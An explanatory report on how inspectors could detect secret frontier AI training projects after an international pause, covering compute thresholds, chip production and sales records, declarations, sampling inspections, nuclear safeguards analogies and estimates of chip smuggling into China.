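# Detecting secret AI training projects after an international pause

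## What a pause would forbid and what a secret project would need

An international pause on AI training is a proposed agreement under which states would stop training the most capable AI systems, or keep that training below a fixed limit. Its advocates mostly fear superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and want nobody to build it before researchers know how to control it. No such agreement is in force at the end of 2026. If one takes effect, the obvious way to cheat will be to sign it, close the visible projects and continue training at an undeclared site. To detect this, an international inspectorate or a rival's intelligence service must know what the agreement forbids and what a secret project requires.

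Two groups have worked out such an agreement in detail. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the research nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains a draft treaty that would halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the widely read forecast AI 2027, recommends Plan A in *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario that starts in July 2026. Plan A would let the world keep adding chips under monitoring.

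### Training, chips and FLOP

A large AI model consists mainly of weights, hundreds of billions to trillions of numbers that determine how it responds. To train the model, a computer runs examples through it, measures the error in its output, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over a vast body of text and other data. Developers usually do most of this in one long pre-training run, then adapt the general model to particular tasks in post-training. Frontier training is training at the scale of the most capable models of the day. Running a finished model to answer questions, called inference, doesn't change its weights.

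Training an AI model consists mostly of multiplications and additions, and an AI chip does huge numbers of these at once. The usual standard for comparing chips is Nvidia's H100, which performs up to 990 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. Analysts add up chips of different kinds by converting their speeds into H100-equivalents (H100e). A data centre houses thousands of these chips, powers and cools them, and links them with fast cables so that they can work on one model together.

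The unit for the size of a training run is the FLOP, one floating-point operation. The total is a simple product:

$$C = N \times r \times u \times t$$

*N* is the number of chips, *r* the operations each can do per second, *u* the fraction of that speed they reach in practice and *t* the running time in seconds. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s can perform 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ FLOP in two years, on somewhat optimistic assumptions (8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the H100's speed, and *u* of one half). By the same arithmetic, 1,000 H100s reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which 1,000 H100s could perform in five weeks. A secret project can use fewer chips and run them for longer, so a cap on *C* is of little use unless someone also tracks *N*.

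Monitors can keep track of *N* because chips are physical objects, whereas anyone can copy algorithms and data across a border in seconds. Advanced chips come from a handful of factories, or fabs. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips used in AI processors, and two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory packaged with them. Only the Dutch company ASML sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which pattern the finest circuits. Scher and colleagues are confident that outsiders could monitor production, but they note that China has an emerging supply chain of its own.

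Computing power is only an indirect measure of danger. Scher and colleagues would rather cap what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. Focusing on specialised chips also leaves a gap, since a project could in principle link ordinary computers together. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that this is not yet much of a worry, because the largest successful decentralised run has reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale and still used AI chips. Plan A estimates that training a frontier model this way would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world, which no government could enlist secretly.

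### A halt: the MIRI draft

The draft sorts training runs by size. The last two columns below show how long a run of each size would take on a small set of chips and on 1,000 chips, under the assumptions above. The figures for 1,000 chips are simply scaled from the smaller case.

| Training run | Rule | On 16 H100s | On 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Free, no report | Up to 7.3 days | Up to 3 hours |
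| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site, approved methods only | 7.3 days to 2 years | 3 hours to 12 days |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | Over 2 years | Over 12 days |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned | Over 73 days | Over 28 hours |

A technical body under the agreement could grant exceptions, such as for self-driving cars or medicine. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the ban slightly below the level of 2025's better models because they expect a given amount of computation to produce more capability each year.

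The pause would rely mainly on its rules for chips. Any set of chips above 16 H100e, whether in one place or linked by a fast network, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would rarely affect hobbyists. States would have 120 days to find all such clusters, move them into declared facilities and hand over a register with locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. They would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction. Any chips a holder leaves out of such a register are undeclared compute, which some writers call dark compute.

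The draft also restricts research on better general-purpose training methods, on training spread across many sites, and on better AI chips and ways to make them. Scher and colleagues call these limits controversial and "normally a bad idea", but include them because, on the historical trend they cite, the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. After three years of that, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would do what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ today, and the smallest cluster worth finding would be 27 times smaller. If the trend continued, monitors would eventually have to track consumer machines. Governments would check compliance by interviewing researchers, following where they work and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. The research limits look like the hardest part of the draft to verify, and Scher and colleagues concede that a small effort on a new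 approach might involve only a few people and ordinary hardware.

### Growth under watch: Plan A

Plan A also begins by stopping new training runs, according to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a consultant's guide to the scenario. In an imagined 2029, the United States proposes the deal and China accepts. Existing models keep running, and each side installs devices in the other's data centres to verify that no new training is happening. Data-centre owners and their suppliers publish their large purchases and sales, starting with firms that have bought more than 10,000 H100e. Within a year the accounts cover every firm with more than about 2,800 H100e, one part in 100,000 of the world's total. Inspectors from each side visit the other's infrastructure, and by the end of the year each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent.

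In the scenario, AI research and development restart in 2030 under four principles. Governments slow progress whenever confidence in safety requires it. Nearly all research becomes public, while inference stays private. Dozens of companies in many countries reach the frontier, instead of a few labs racing in secret. Developers get their gains more from larger training runs than from new algorithms. The reasoning is that a government can switch off a data centre but can't recall an algorithm. Developers bring AI to the level of top human experts by 2035, hold it there, and resume cautious progress towards superintelligence in 2040. Rodriguez and Cox add, in their summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's six writers, that each country would regulate its own companies and everyone could check the others, with no single global regulator.

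As a backstop, China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its new ones in Mongolia, so either government could expect to lose its hardware if it broke the deal.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the scenario, argues for slowing growth rather than stopping it, because the biggest risk of going too slowly is that the deal falls apart. The US-Russian nuclear treaty New START broke down in 2023 and expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. On this view, it is better to use the time an agreement provides before it weakens.

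The two schemes imply different ways for a monitor to judge the danger of a hidden stock of chips. In the scenario, the world's computing power grows from roughly 280 million H100e in 2029 (the figure implied by the reporting threshold) to 60 billion in 2034. A hoard that made up 1 percent of the total at the start would be about 0.005 percent five years later, and Rodriguez and Cox report the claim that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. Scher and colleagues argue that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share. Share is the right measure if a secret project is dangerous because it might overtake everybody else, but outgrowing the hoard helps little if a single superintelligence anywhere would be a catastrophe. Plan A's open projects also stop advancing in 2035, which gives a hidden one five years to narrow the gap.

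Neither scheme is close to adoption. Scher and colleagues say the political will for their scheme does not exist, and five of Plan A's writers put the chance that Plan A happens at 3 to 15 percent.

### The inputs of a secret project

Under either agreement, a secret project needs chips, a site, power and cooling, skilled people, and algorithms or a model to start from.

A secret project can get chips in three ways. A state or company can hold back part of its existing stock before the agreement takes effect (Plan A assumes that about 1 percent of sales cannot be traced to a final location). After the agreement takes effect, it can divert chips from a shipment, a declared data centre or a pile of supposedly broken processors. It can also make new chips in secret, which takes a hidden fab and the lithography machines, memory and packaging that advanced chips require.

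The chips determine what site, power supply and cooling a secret project needs. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, so a large cluster needs both a large power supply and a way to remove the heat. More efficient chips would reduce both needs, which is one reason the MIRI draft restricts research on them. A secret project could also make each site smaller through distributed training, in which chips at several sites train one model and exchange updates over a network. Scher and colleagues think that large secret state-run AI facilities probably don't exist today, but they expect that to change as governments understand the stakes.

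The researchers a secret project would need are scarce. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and they report a common belief that only some hundreds of researchers are critical to frontier work. The head of Amazon's AGI lab said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large amount of computing power. Far more people have a general knowledge of the field (the top conferences draw about 70,000), so a secret project could recruit less famous researchers, but it would progress more slowly.

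The starting model is the hardest input for monitors to control. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, and had publicly released the weights of many of them. A secret project could start from one of these, which is why the draft sets a separate, lower limit for further training of old models.

Plan A takes a risk with new algorithms. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo asked AI companies to be transparent about "everything but the model weights", which would let a hidden team read the same research as everybody else. In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, a critic argued that somebody would probably find and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. The critic wanted such knowledge confined to cleared researchers in American and Chinese labs. Another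 participant made the good point that both governments would then have the algorithm, and that they are probably the best placed to run it in secret. Restricting publication would therefore delay everyone except the most likely cheats.

A state could also break the agreement by running forbidden training in a declared data centre, on chips that inspectors already know about. That is a different problem, and monitors would check for it by verifying how those chips are used.

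### Collection without consent and inspection by right

One way for monitors to look for undeclared chips is through national technical means, which are the satellites, signals interception, thermal imaging and other remote methods that a state uses without the other side's consent. States need no treaty to use them, though treaties can protect them. The main US-Soviet arms control agreements, from SALT I in 1972 to START I in 1991, obliged each side not to interfere with the other's monitoring by these means.

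Inspectors can see inside a building, which satellites can't, but only where a state has agreed to inspections. Routine inspections cover declared facilities. The MIRI draft also provides for challenge inspections, an idea taken from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which are short-notice visits to undeclared sites. An executive council, initially just the United States and China, would have to approve each challenge inspection by consensus, so either country could initially block inspections of its own sites, where suspicion is likely to fall.

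Whether states could make any of this work depends partly on preparation. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) finds workable ways to verify some international AI agreements, but serious technical and political barriers to verifying others, such as detailed rules on AI in weapons. It argues that investing in verification research now would reduce the costs and security concerns that hinder verification later.

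### Where politics stands at the end of 2026

Calls to slow AI development spread to the AI companies in 2026. After a security breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Some of his researchers signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". By September, OpenAI was in an "existential debate" over how far and how fast to go, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

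In late September the United States and China announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, described a channel for AI incidents alongside the dialogue. On 11 November the Russian state outlet Sputnik quoted the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that the dialogue was under way and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

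Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and that Washington would continue to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that no written statement from the talks includes the understanding on military AI. Officials have described no measure that would cap training, count chips or allow inspections of data centres.

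A pause has some support in Congress. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called in November for one "with urgency", along with a ban on superintelligence. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The AI Futures Project has turned to smaller steps. In November it proposed verified disclosures of how compute is allocated, which it called a first step toward controlling the pace of frontier AI development.

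## Deciding how much hidden computing power is too much

Inspectors will miss some chips that drop out of the records or stay in small private clusters, but most of those won't matter. Inspectors need to know how much undeclared compute is enough to train a dangerous model, and how quickly they must find that much, since finding it after the model exists is too late. Nuclear inspectors already set an amount and a deadline in this way.

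### The nuclear model

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert material from civilian nuclear plants into weapons. Its *Safeguards Glossary* gives each material a significant quantity, which is roughly the smallest amount a state might be able to turn into a bomb. For plutonium, this is 8 kg. The figure allows for losses in processing, so it differs from the critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction.

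The agency also estimates a conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb.

| Diverted material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7 to 10 days |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1 to 3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months |

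The IAEA bases these times on deliberately pessimistic assumptions. It supposes that the state already has every plant it needs, has rehearsed the process with dummy parts and has built the rest of the bomb. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the agency's rule that inspectors should be able to detect a diversion in roughly the conversion time. A store of plutonium metal therefore needs much more frequent checks than a stock of fresh reactor fuel. The rule allows longer detection times in a state where the agency has concluded that there is no undeclared material or activity.

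Inspectors look for both sudden removals of nuclear material and gradual removals that add up to a significant quantity over an accounting period. For each state, the IAEA can set a required probability of detecting the loss of one significant quantity within a given time. It expects the risk of early detection to deter some states from trying.

### From kilograms to chips

For a pause on AI, the material is computing capacity and the conversion time is the time a training run takes. That follows from the formula for the size of a run, solved for time:

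$$t = \frac{C}{N \times r \times u}$$

As before, *C* is the total FLOP, *N* the number of chips, *r* the speed of each chip and *u* the fraction of that speed the chips reach. Suppose each H100e can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and the project achieves 40 percent of this. As of September 2025, the largest training run with a published estimate had used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Nobody has published an estimate for the closed models of 2026, so we use this older figure as a benchmark.

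| Hidden chips (H100e) | Time for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4 years |
| 40,000 | 1 year |
| 100,000 | 145 days |
| 160,000 | 90 days |
| 500,000 | 29 days |

Scher and colleagues make more optimistic assumptions about speed, which would cut every time in the table by about 60 percent. On the other hand, a real project would also need chips for experiments and failed runs. The table follows the nuclear convention of assuming that the building, staff and code are ready.

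A monitor that knows how long it needs to find a project can also use the table to decide how small a hoard it must be able to detect. If it can count on finding a project within a year, the threshold is 40,000 H100e, but if it might take four years, the threshold falls to 10,000. Time matters less for plutonium, because half a significant quantity is still half a significant quantity ten years later, whereas 5,000 chips can do the work of 10,000 by running for twice as long. For a pause with no end date, it would make more sense to set the limit in chip-years. One H100e performs about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in a year, and the yardstick run takes about 40,000 chip-years.

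The weak point of the analogy is *C*. Physicists know how much plutonium a bomb needs, but Scher and colleagues say nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities. They set their ban at 10²⁴ FLOP because they think a limit that is too high would be far worse than one that is too low. About 80 H100e could do that much computing in a year. If a dangerous system instead needed a hundred times the yardstick run, the one-year quantity would be 4 million H100e. The significant quantity for AI could therefore be anywhere from the contents of a small server room to a sizeable fraction of all the chips in a country, almost entirely because *C* is uncertain.

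The draft requires holders to declare any cluster above 16 H100e. This threshold spares small holders from keeping accounts, much like the IAEA's exemption for gram quantities of fissile material inside instruments. A cheat could still gather many exempt clusters, so monitors also need a limit on the hidden total.

### What lowers the threshold

Suppose a monitor settles on 40,000 H100e. That figure would start to go out of date as soon as the pause began. Better training methods reduce the FLOP needed for a given result, and a project that begins with somebody else's model can skip part of the work. Both effects fit into one expression for the smallest hoard that matters:

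$$N^{*} = \frac{(1 - s) \times C}{g^{y} \times r \times u \times t}$$

Here *g* is the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, *y* is the number of years since the pause began, and *s* is the share of the training run that a project skips by starting from an existing model.

On the historical trend that Scher and colleagues cite, *g* is about 3. Researchers achieved that rate while they published freely and ran large experiments, and a pause would remove some of those advantages. A MIRI post on secret projects guesses that algorithmic progress might fall to about 33 percent of its current rate if the 500 most important researchers stopped frontier work. A threefold gain would then take three years instead of one, which makes *g* about 1.44. The post calls its numbers uncertain gut estimates, but they give a reasonable range to plan for, from a *g* of 3 if the research restrictions fail to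 well under 1.5 if they work.

How much computation a project saves by starting from an existing model depends on which model it gets. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download, took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, according to Scher and colleagues. That is one percent of the yardstick run, so counting only raw computation, starting from it would lower the threshold by only one percent. A stolen copy of a frontier model could save nearly all of the run's computation.

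The raw count can be misleading, however, because a project need not repeat the pre-training. It can take an existing model and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 from DeepSeek-V3 largely in this way. Scher and colleagues estimate that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, including the 3 × 10²⁴ used to train V3, so the additional training took roughly 10²⁴. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100e could do that in a month. If further training of this kind is enough to make an old model dangerous, the relevant threshold is in the hundreds or low thousands of chips. If danger requires a much larger base model, existing models with open weights help a cheat much less.

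Stolen weights would be more valuable under Plan A than under a halt. Under a halt, the best available model stays at the level it had reached when the pause began. Under Plan A, legal models reach the level of top human experts by 2035, and a thief who stole one would skip most of the development. The plan relies on physical security to prevent theft. As Astral Codex Ten describes it, the data centres' outside connections would be so slow that copying the weights out would take decades, and guards would search people for USB drives.

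AI that does AI research would change the acceptable limit most, because the hidden chips could then run the researchers as well as the training. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* examines whether AI could improve its own software in a runaway loop. Progress on a fixed set of chips speeds up if each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles the software's efficiency, and slows down if the gain is less than a doubling.

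In the first case, *g* would depend on what the secret project had already built, rather than on the outside world. A monitor would then have to set the significant quantity at the amount of compute that could produce an automated researcher, which may be much less than a superintelligence needs. MIRI's paper predicts that verification will be harder once AI drives research, and gives this as a main reason to reach an agreement sooner. Plan A also describes secret projects as much more worrying if the deal starts after AI has automated coding.

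### How fast a small project could advance

The MIRI and Plan A teams disagree about what a secret project could discover for itself. If research takes huge numbers of chips, a small hidden project will fall further and further behind and may never become dangerous. But if testing good ideas takes only a few chips, a small project with some clever people could become dangerous.

The best evidence that algorithmic improvements can take little computing power to develop comes from Barnett (2025), who catalogued 36 pre-training improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he estimated the total FLOP its developers used and the speed of their hardware. MIRI reports that developers created and tested about two thirds of the improvements with less computing power than 16 H100s provide, and that about two thirds took less than 10²² FLOP. Those are almost exactly the limits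 below which the draft treaty requires no declaration or approval. Even with full compliance, its chip rules would have blocked only about a third of the improvements. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, even if they are as strict as eight H100s or the amount of computation used to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model.

This is good evidence that chip limits won't hold *g* at 1. It is weaker evidence that a small secret team could keep up, because the catalogue covers only ideas that were good enough to enter two leading models, and a secret team would also have to spend resources on ideas that fail. The catalogue also doesn't weight innovations by how much they helped, so the resource-intensive third could account for most of the gain. Barnett also found that, among innovations that used significant resources, the requirements double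 every year. At that rate, the same kind of work would take 32 times the resources after five years, so a team with a fixed stock of chips would lose access to more of these innovations over time.

Developers also have to check that an idea which works in a small model still works in a large one. The draft takes advantage of this by requiring inspectors to see the code of any declared run above 10²² FLOP and compare it with a list of approved methods. A secret team therefore couldn't test a new method at scale on monitored chips without exposing it. The team would have to use its own hidden chips, which MIRI acknowledges the rule doesn't cover.

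Plan A argues that a secret project would progress much more slowly because it would have far less compute, a key driver of progress. In the branch of the scenario where somebody cheats, the secret project has about 500,000 H100e. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and about half of these are used for AI research and development. Astral Codex Ten reports the Plan A team's estimate that a project with 1.5 percent of the world's compute would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop of AI improving AI that could give its owner a decisive advantage.

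A rough calculation shows what the estimate depends on. Suppose the speed of research is proportional to computing power raised to an exponent α. If α is 1, half the chips give half the speed, and if α is low, extra chips add little. Suppose also that the open world, if it raced, would need one more year, which is roughly the scenario's forecast for 2029. A secret project with 500,000 H100e has 1/200 of the open world's research compute.

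| α | Time needed with 500,000 H100e | Time needed with 3 million H100e (1.5 percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 years | 33 years |
| 0.5 | 14 years | 6 years |
| 0.3 | 5 years | 3 years |

This is far cruder than the team's own model, and it leaves out the number and quality of the researchers. But it shows that a project with much less compute would be much slower only if α is fairly high. Barnett's results suggest a lower α for the kind of pre-training research he studied. A participant in the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement claimed instead that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. Both could be right if many innovations need little compute but most of the benefit comes from a few that need a lot, or appears only in very large training runs. Nobody has settled this, so a monitor would be unwise to rely on a high α.

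The calculation also assumes that the secret team has to make its own discoveries. Plan A acknowledges that the team could learn from the open projects, and says that limiting such leaks is one of the main reasons for AI to grow through added chips instead of better algorithms. Yet the plan also makes nearly all research public. Buteau's *AI 2040 Is a Governance Plan, Not a Forecast* points out that after years of public progress, a much smaller amount of compute might be enough, and cheats might not need a giant visible data centre. The plan's defenders reply that it includes serious efforts to slow algorithmic progress. If those efforts work, there will be little to leak, but if they fail, publication will give the secret project most of the world's gains, and its small share of compute will slow it much less than the estimate of a decade suggests.

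Even a slow project could become dangerous in absolute terms. In one year, 500,000 H100e could perform 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about twelve times the yardstick run. Under a halt like the one in the MIRI scheme, no open projects would be competing with it, so its small share of the world's compute is almost no reassurance.

### The threshold over a ten-year pause

The table below applies the expression for *N\** to a ten-year pause. It shows how many hidden H100e could match the yardstick run in one year at different rates of algorithmic progress, with no help from a starting model.

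| Yearly efficiency gain (*g*) | At the start | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 40,000 | 28,000 | 16,000 | 6,400 |
| 1.44 (a third of the historical pace) | 40,000 | 19,000 | 6,300 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 40,000 | 9,900 | 1,200 | 39 |
| 3 (the historical trend) | 40,000 | 4,400 | 160 | Fewer than 1 |

The last figure shouldn't be taken literally, because a large model wouldn't fit in the memory of a single chip, and a trend from a period of rapid, open research may not continue for another decade. If a dangerous system needs a hundred times the computing power of the yardstick run, every number in the table is a hundred times larger. Even so, the rows differ greatly. After ten years, a regime that held *g* at 1.2 would be looking for thousands of chips, while one that let it stay at 2 would be looking for a few dozen. Over a long pause, restraining research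 therefore does more to keep the threshold high than finding the last few percent of the chips, although research is much harder to police.

Chips wear out, which helps the monitor. MIRI expects the hidden stock to shrink as chips burn out and break, but knows of no good estimate of how long this takes. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, notes that earlier generations of AI chips remained in use for frontier training for roughly four years. But companies replace chips when better ones come out, whereas a secret project with no other supply would keep its chips running for as long as it could. If a fraction *d* of the stock fails each year, its effective power still grows whenever (1 − *d*) × *g* is greater than 1. The project would have to lose more than a sixth of its chips every year before the stock became less dangerous at a *g* of 1.2, and more than two thirds at a *g* of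 3. Attrition could therefore contain a secret project if research had nearly stopped, but would be unlikely to otherwise.

Monitors could lower their limits as the threshold falls. Scher and colleagues would allow changes to the draft's training limits after it takes effect, and Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, suggests updating such limits so that they still cover high-risk development as algorithms improve. But at a *g* of 3, after about seven years, a cluster of 16 H100e could match the yardstick run in a year's work. Lowering the limits below that size would stop working, because monitors would have to track hardware that universities and small firms own in large numbers. Astral Codex Ten argues that once people can train a dangerous AI on academic-grade hardware, agreements between rivals who don't trust each other become impossible,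 because anyone could hide a few scattered supercomputers. Plan A is meant to finish its work before then, within a decade or two.

To lower the limits at the right time, monitors would need to know how far a secret team could have got, but after years without frontier research they might have little idea. MIRI discusses having the international authorities run a closely supervised "shadow" project, with only as many chips as they expect a cheat to have, to see what it could achieve. This would test *g*, *s* and α directly instead of guessing at them, but it would also involve some of the research that the agreement exists to prevent. The author is undecided, sometimes comparing the idea to security teams' penetration testing of their own systems and sometimes to chasing "a ghost off of a cliff".

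## Counting existing chips and finding the missing ones

Inspectors can look for undeclared compute most directly by working out how many AI chips exist and subtracting those they can account for. Chips suit this method better than plutonium because inspectors can count them individually, whereas they can only estimate how much plutonium is stuck in a reprocessing plant's pipes. Errors in a chip count come from paperwork, such as a seller recording the wrong buyer or an owner scrapping a server without noting it. Following chips from the factory also looks more promising than searching for hidden buildings, because distributed training could let a project spread its chips over several ordinary-looking sites.

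### Production and sales records

Inspectors would start with the manufacturers, because so few firms make AI chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites an estimate that the leading chip designers have supplied 20 million H100e in total. Inspectors with access to company accounts could check such a figure. Fabs record how many usable dies (the pieces of silicon that become processors) they get from each wafer, packaging firms record how many dies they join to memory, and memory makers record how much HBM they deliver. Each processor model uses a fixed number of HBM stacks, so the memory deliveries give a second count of the processors. China's chip makers would have to open their past accounts too, but outsiders have less data to check those against.

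A chipmaker's production total can be right even when its customer list is wrong. According to the Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem*, Huawei used shell companies to buy more than two million advanced dies from TSMC in violation of US export controls, and TSMC faced a $1 billion fine. TSMC presumably knew how many dies it had sold, but its records listed the wrong buyers.

After the factory, chips usually pass to a server maker such as Supermicro and then to a cloud company or a reseller, so inspectors have to match the records of each sale with those of the next. US licences for chip exports to China already require sellers to identify the final users, restrict resale and prevent unauthorised remote access. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) argues that compliance with these conditions is very hard to verify inside China, because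 buyers can redirect chips after import and shell companies can hide who benefits. A pause with inspection rights would make verification easier, since inspectors could visit the buyer and ask to see the chips.

### Declarations and physical counts

Next, owners declare the chips they have. Without declarations, outsiders see only a small part of the stock. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) collected public data on more than 500 systems worldwide and estimates that these are only 10 to 20 percent of the total. Governments may also prefer to keep outsiders uncertain. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes concealing both strengths and weaknesses as part of China's strategy for competing with the United States in AI.

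Most commercial owners would have a good reason to declare their chips. The MIRI draft lets them keep running existing models on monitored chips, so MIRI's post on secret projects predicts that a strong legal market for chips will continue. A company that hid its chips would give up that income and risk punishment. These incentives would not deter a government that wants the chips for a secret project.

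A declaration also has to state where each chip physically is. ChinaTalk estimates China's compute at 2.8 million H100 equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, but this includes chips in other countries that Chinese companies use over the internet. Unless all states follow the same rule for declaring such chips, two countries could both list the same chip, or each could leave it for the other to list.

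The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that self-reporting does not replace outside verification. Fortunately, inspectors don't have to look at every chip. If a fraction *f* of the chips on a site's register are absent or aren't the model they should be, and inspectors check *n* of them at random, the probability that they find at least one discrepancy is approximately:

$$P = 1 - (1 - f)^n$$

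Suppose a data centre declares 100,000 chips and someone has removed 1,000 of them. Inspectors who check 300 declared chips at random have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If only 100 are gone, they need about 3,000 checks for the same chance. After finding one discrepancy, they could count the whole site. But sampling only tests the declarations, so it can't find an undeclared site.

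Inspectors also have to be sure that each chip is the one on the register. They can't rely on labels alone: in written testimony to a US House committee, Allen cited a report that smugglers had put copied serial numbers on other servers before an inspection. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* recommends not relying on seals, cryptographic keys or a chip's physical "fingerprint" as the only defence against counterfeits. Inspectors could compare the label with the identity stored inside the chip, then run a test calculation to see whether the chip performs as its model should.

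### The chip balance

Once inspectors have these records, they can calculate how many chips are missing:

$$\text{missing} = \text{produced} - \text{declared} - \text{documented losses}$$

Suppose manufacturers have produced 20 million H100e, owners declare 19 million, and records show that another 500,000 were destroyed, leaving 500,000 missing. If the production figure is wrong by only 1 percent, the true number missing could be anywhere from 300,000 to 700,000. Even if the account balanced exactly, the same error could mean that as many as 200,000 H100e were missing, five times the 40,000 that could match the yardstick run in a year.

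As the total stock of chips grows, inspectors must account for a larger percentage of it to rule out a hoard of a given size. To rule out a hoard of 40,000 H100e, they would have to account for 99.8 percent of a stock of 20 million, but 99.986 percent of the roughly 280 million that Plan A's scenario implies for 2029. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, an essay by one of the scenario's writers, makes the same point about monitoring chips for rogue use.

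Converting everything into H100e adds errors. A B200, from a later generation of Nvidia chips, counts as roughly 2.5 H100e, so if a clerk records one as an H100, the total is about 1.5 H100e too low. Inspectors would do better to keep a separate balance for each model, in whole chips, and convert only at the end.

Inspectors could avoid much of the remaining error by comparing lists of serial numbers instead of totals. If the manufacturer lists every chip it sold and the owners list every chip they hold, comparing the lists shows which chips are missing and the last recorded buyer of each. An inspector can then ask a named company what happened to 5,000 particular chips. A gap of 5,000 in a total of 20 million doesn't show which company to ask, and may just be an error.

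Many of the chips still missing after the count will have innocent explanations. Owners who scrapped chips before the agreement had no reason to keep proof. If they threw away 2 percent of a stock of 20 million H100e without records, that alone would leave 400,000 unaccounted for. If another 1 percent were in clusters of up to 16 H100e, which the MIRI draft exempts, owners could legally leave 200,000 H100e undeclared, in at least 12,500 clusters. Sellers' records could explain some of these gaps, but inspectors would probably never account for every chip.

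### What chip smuggling shows

The best real-world test of sales records comes from US export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI, the research institute that put the world's stock at 20 million H100e, estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 percent of the world's stock and a third of China's.

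Epoch reached this figure by estimating the same flow from both ends. On the export side, it added up public allegations about chips that had left legal supply chains or gone missing. These came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, and two cases made up almost 90 percent of the total. Epoch then assumed that the reports were about 80 percent accurate, and that investigators and journalists had noticed about 25 percent of all diversion. Those two adjustments would give:

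$$\frac{282{,}000 \times 0.8}{0.25} \approx 900{,}000$$

Epoch's median for the export side is lower, at 530,000 H100e, partly because Epoch also discounts individual cases. For example, it counts between half and all of the diversion alleged in the largest case.

The share of smuggling that anybody notices is the most important and least certain number in this calculation. Epoch based it partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent). Its main text gives a range of 10 to 80 percent, while a note gives 10 to 60 percent.

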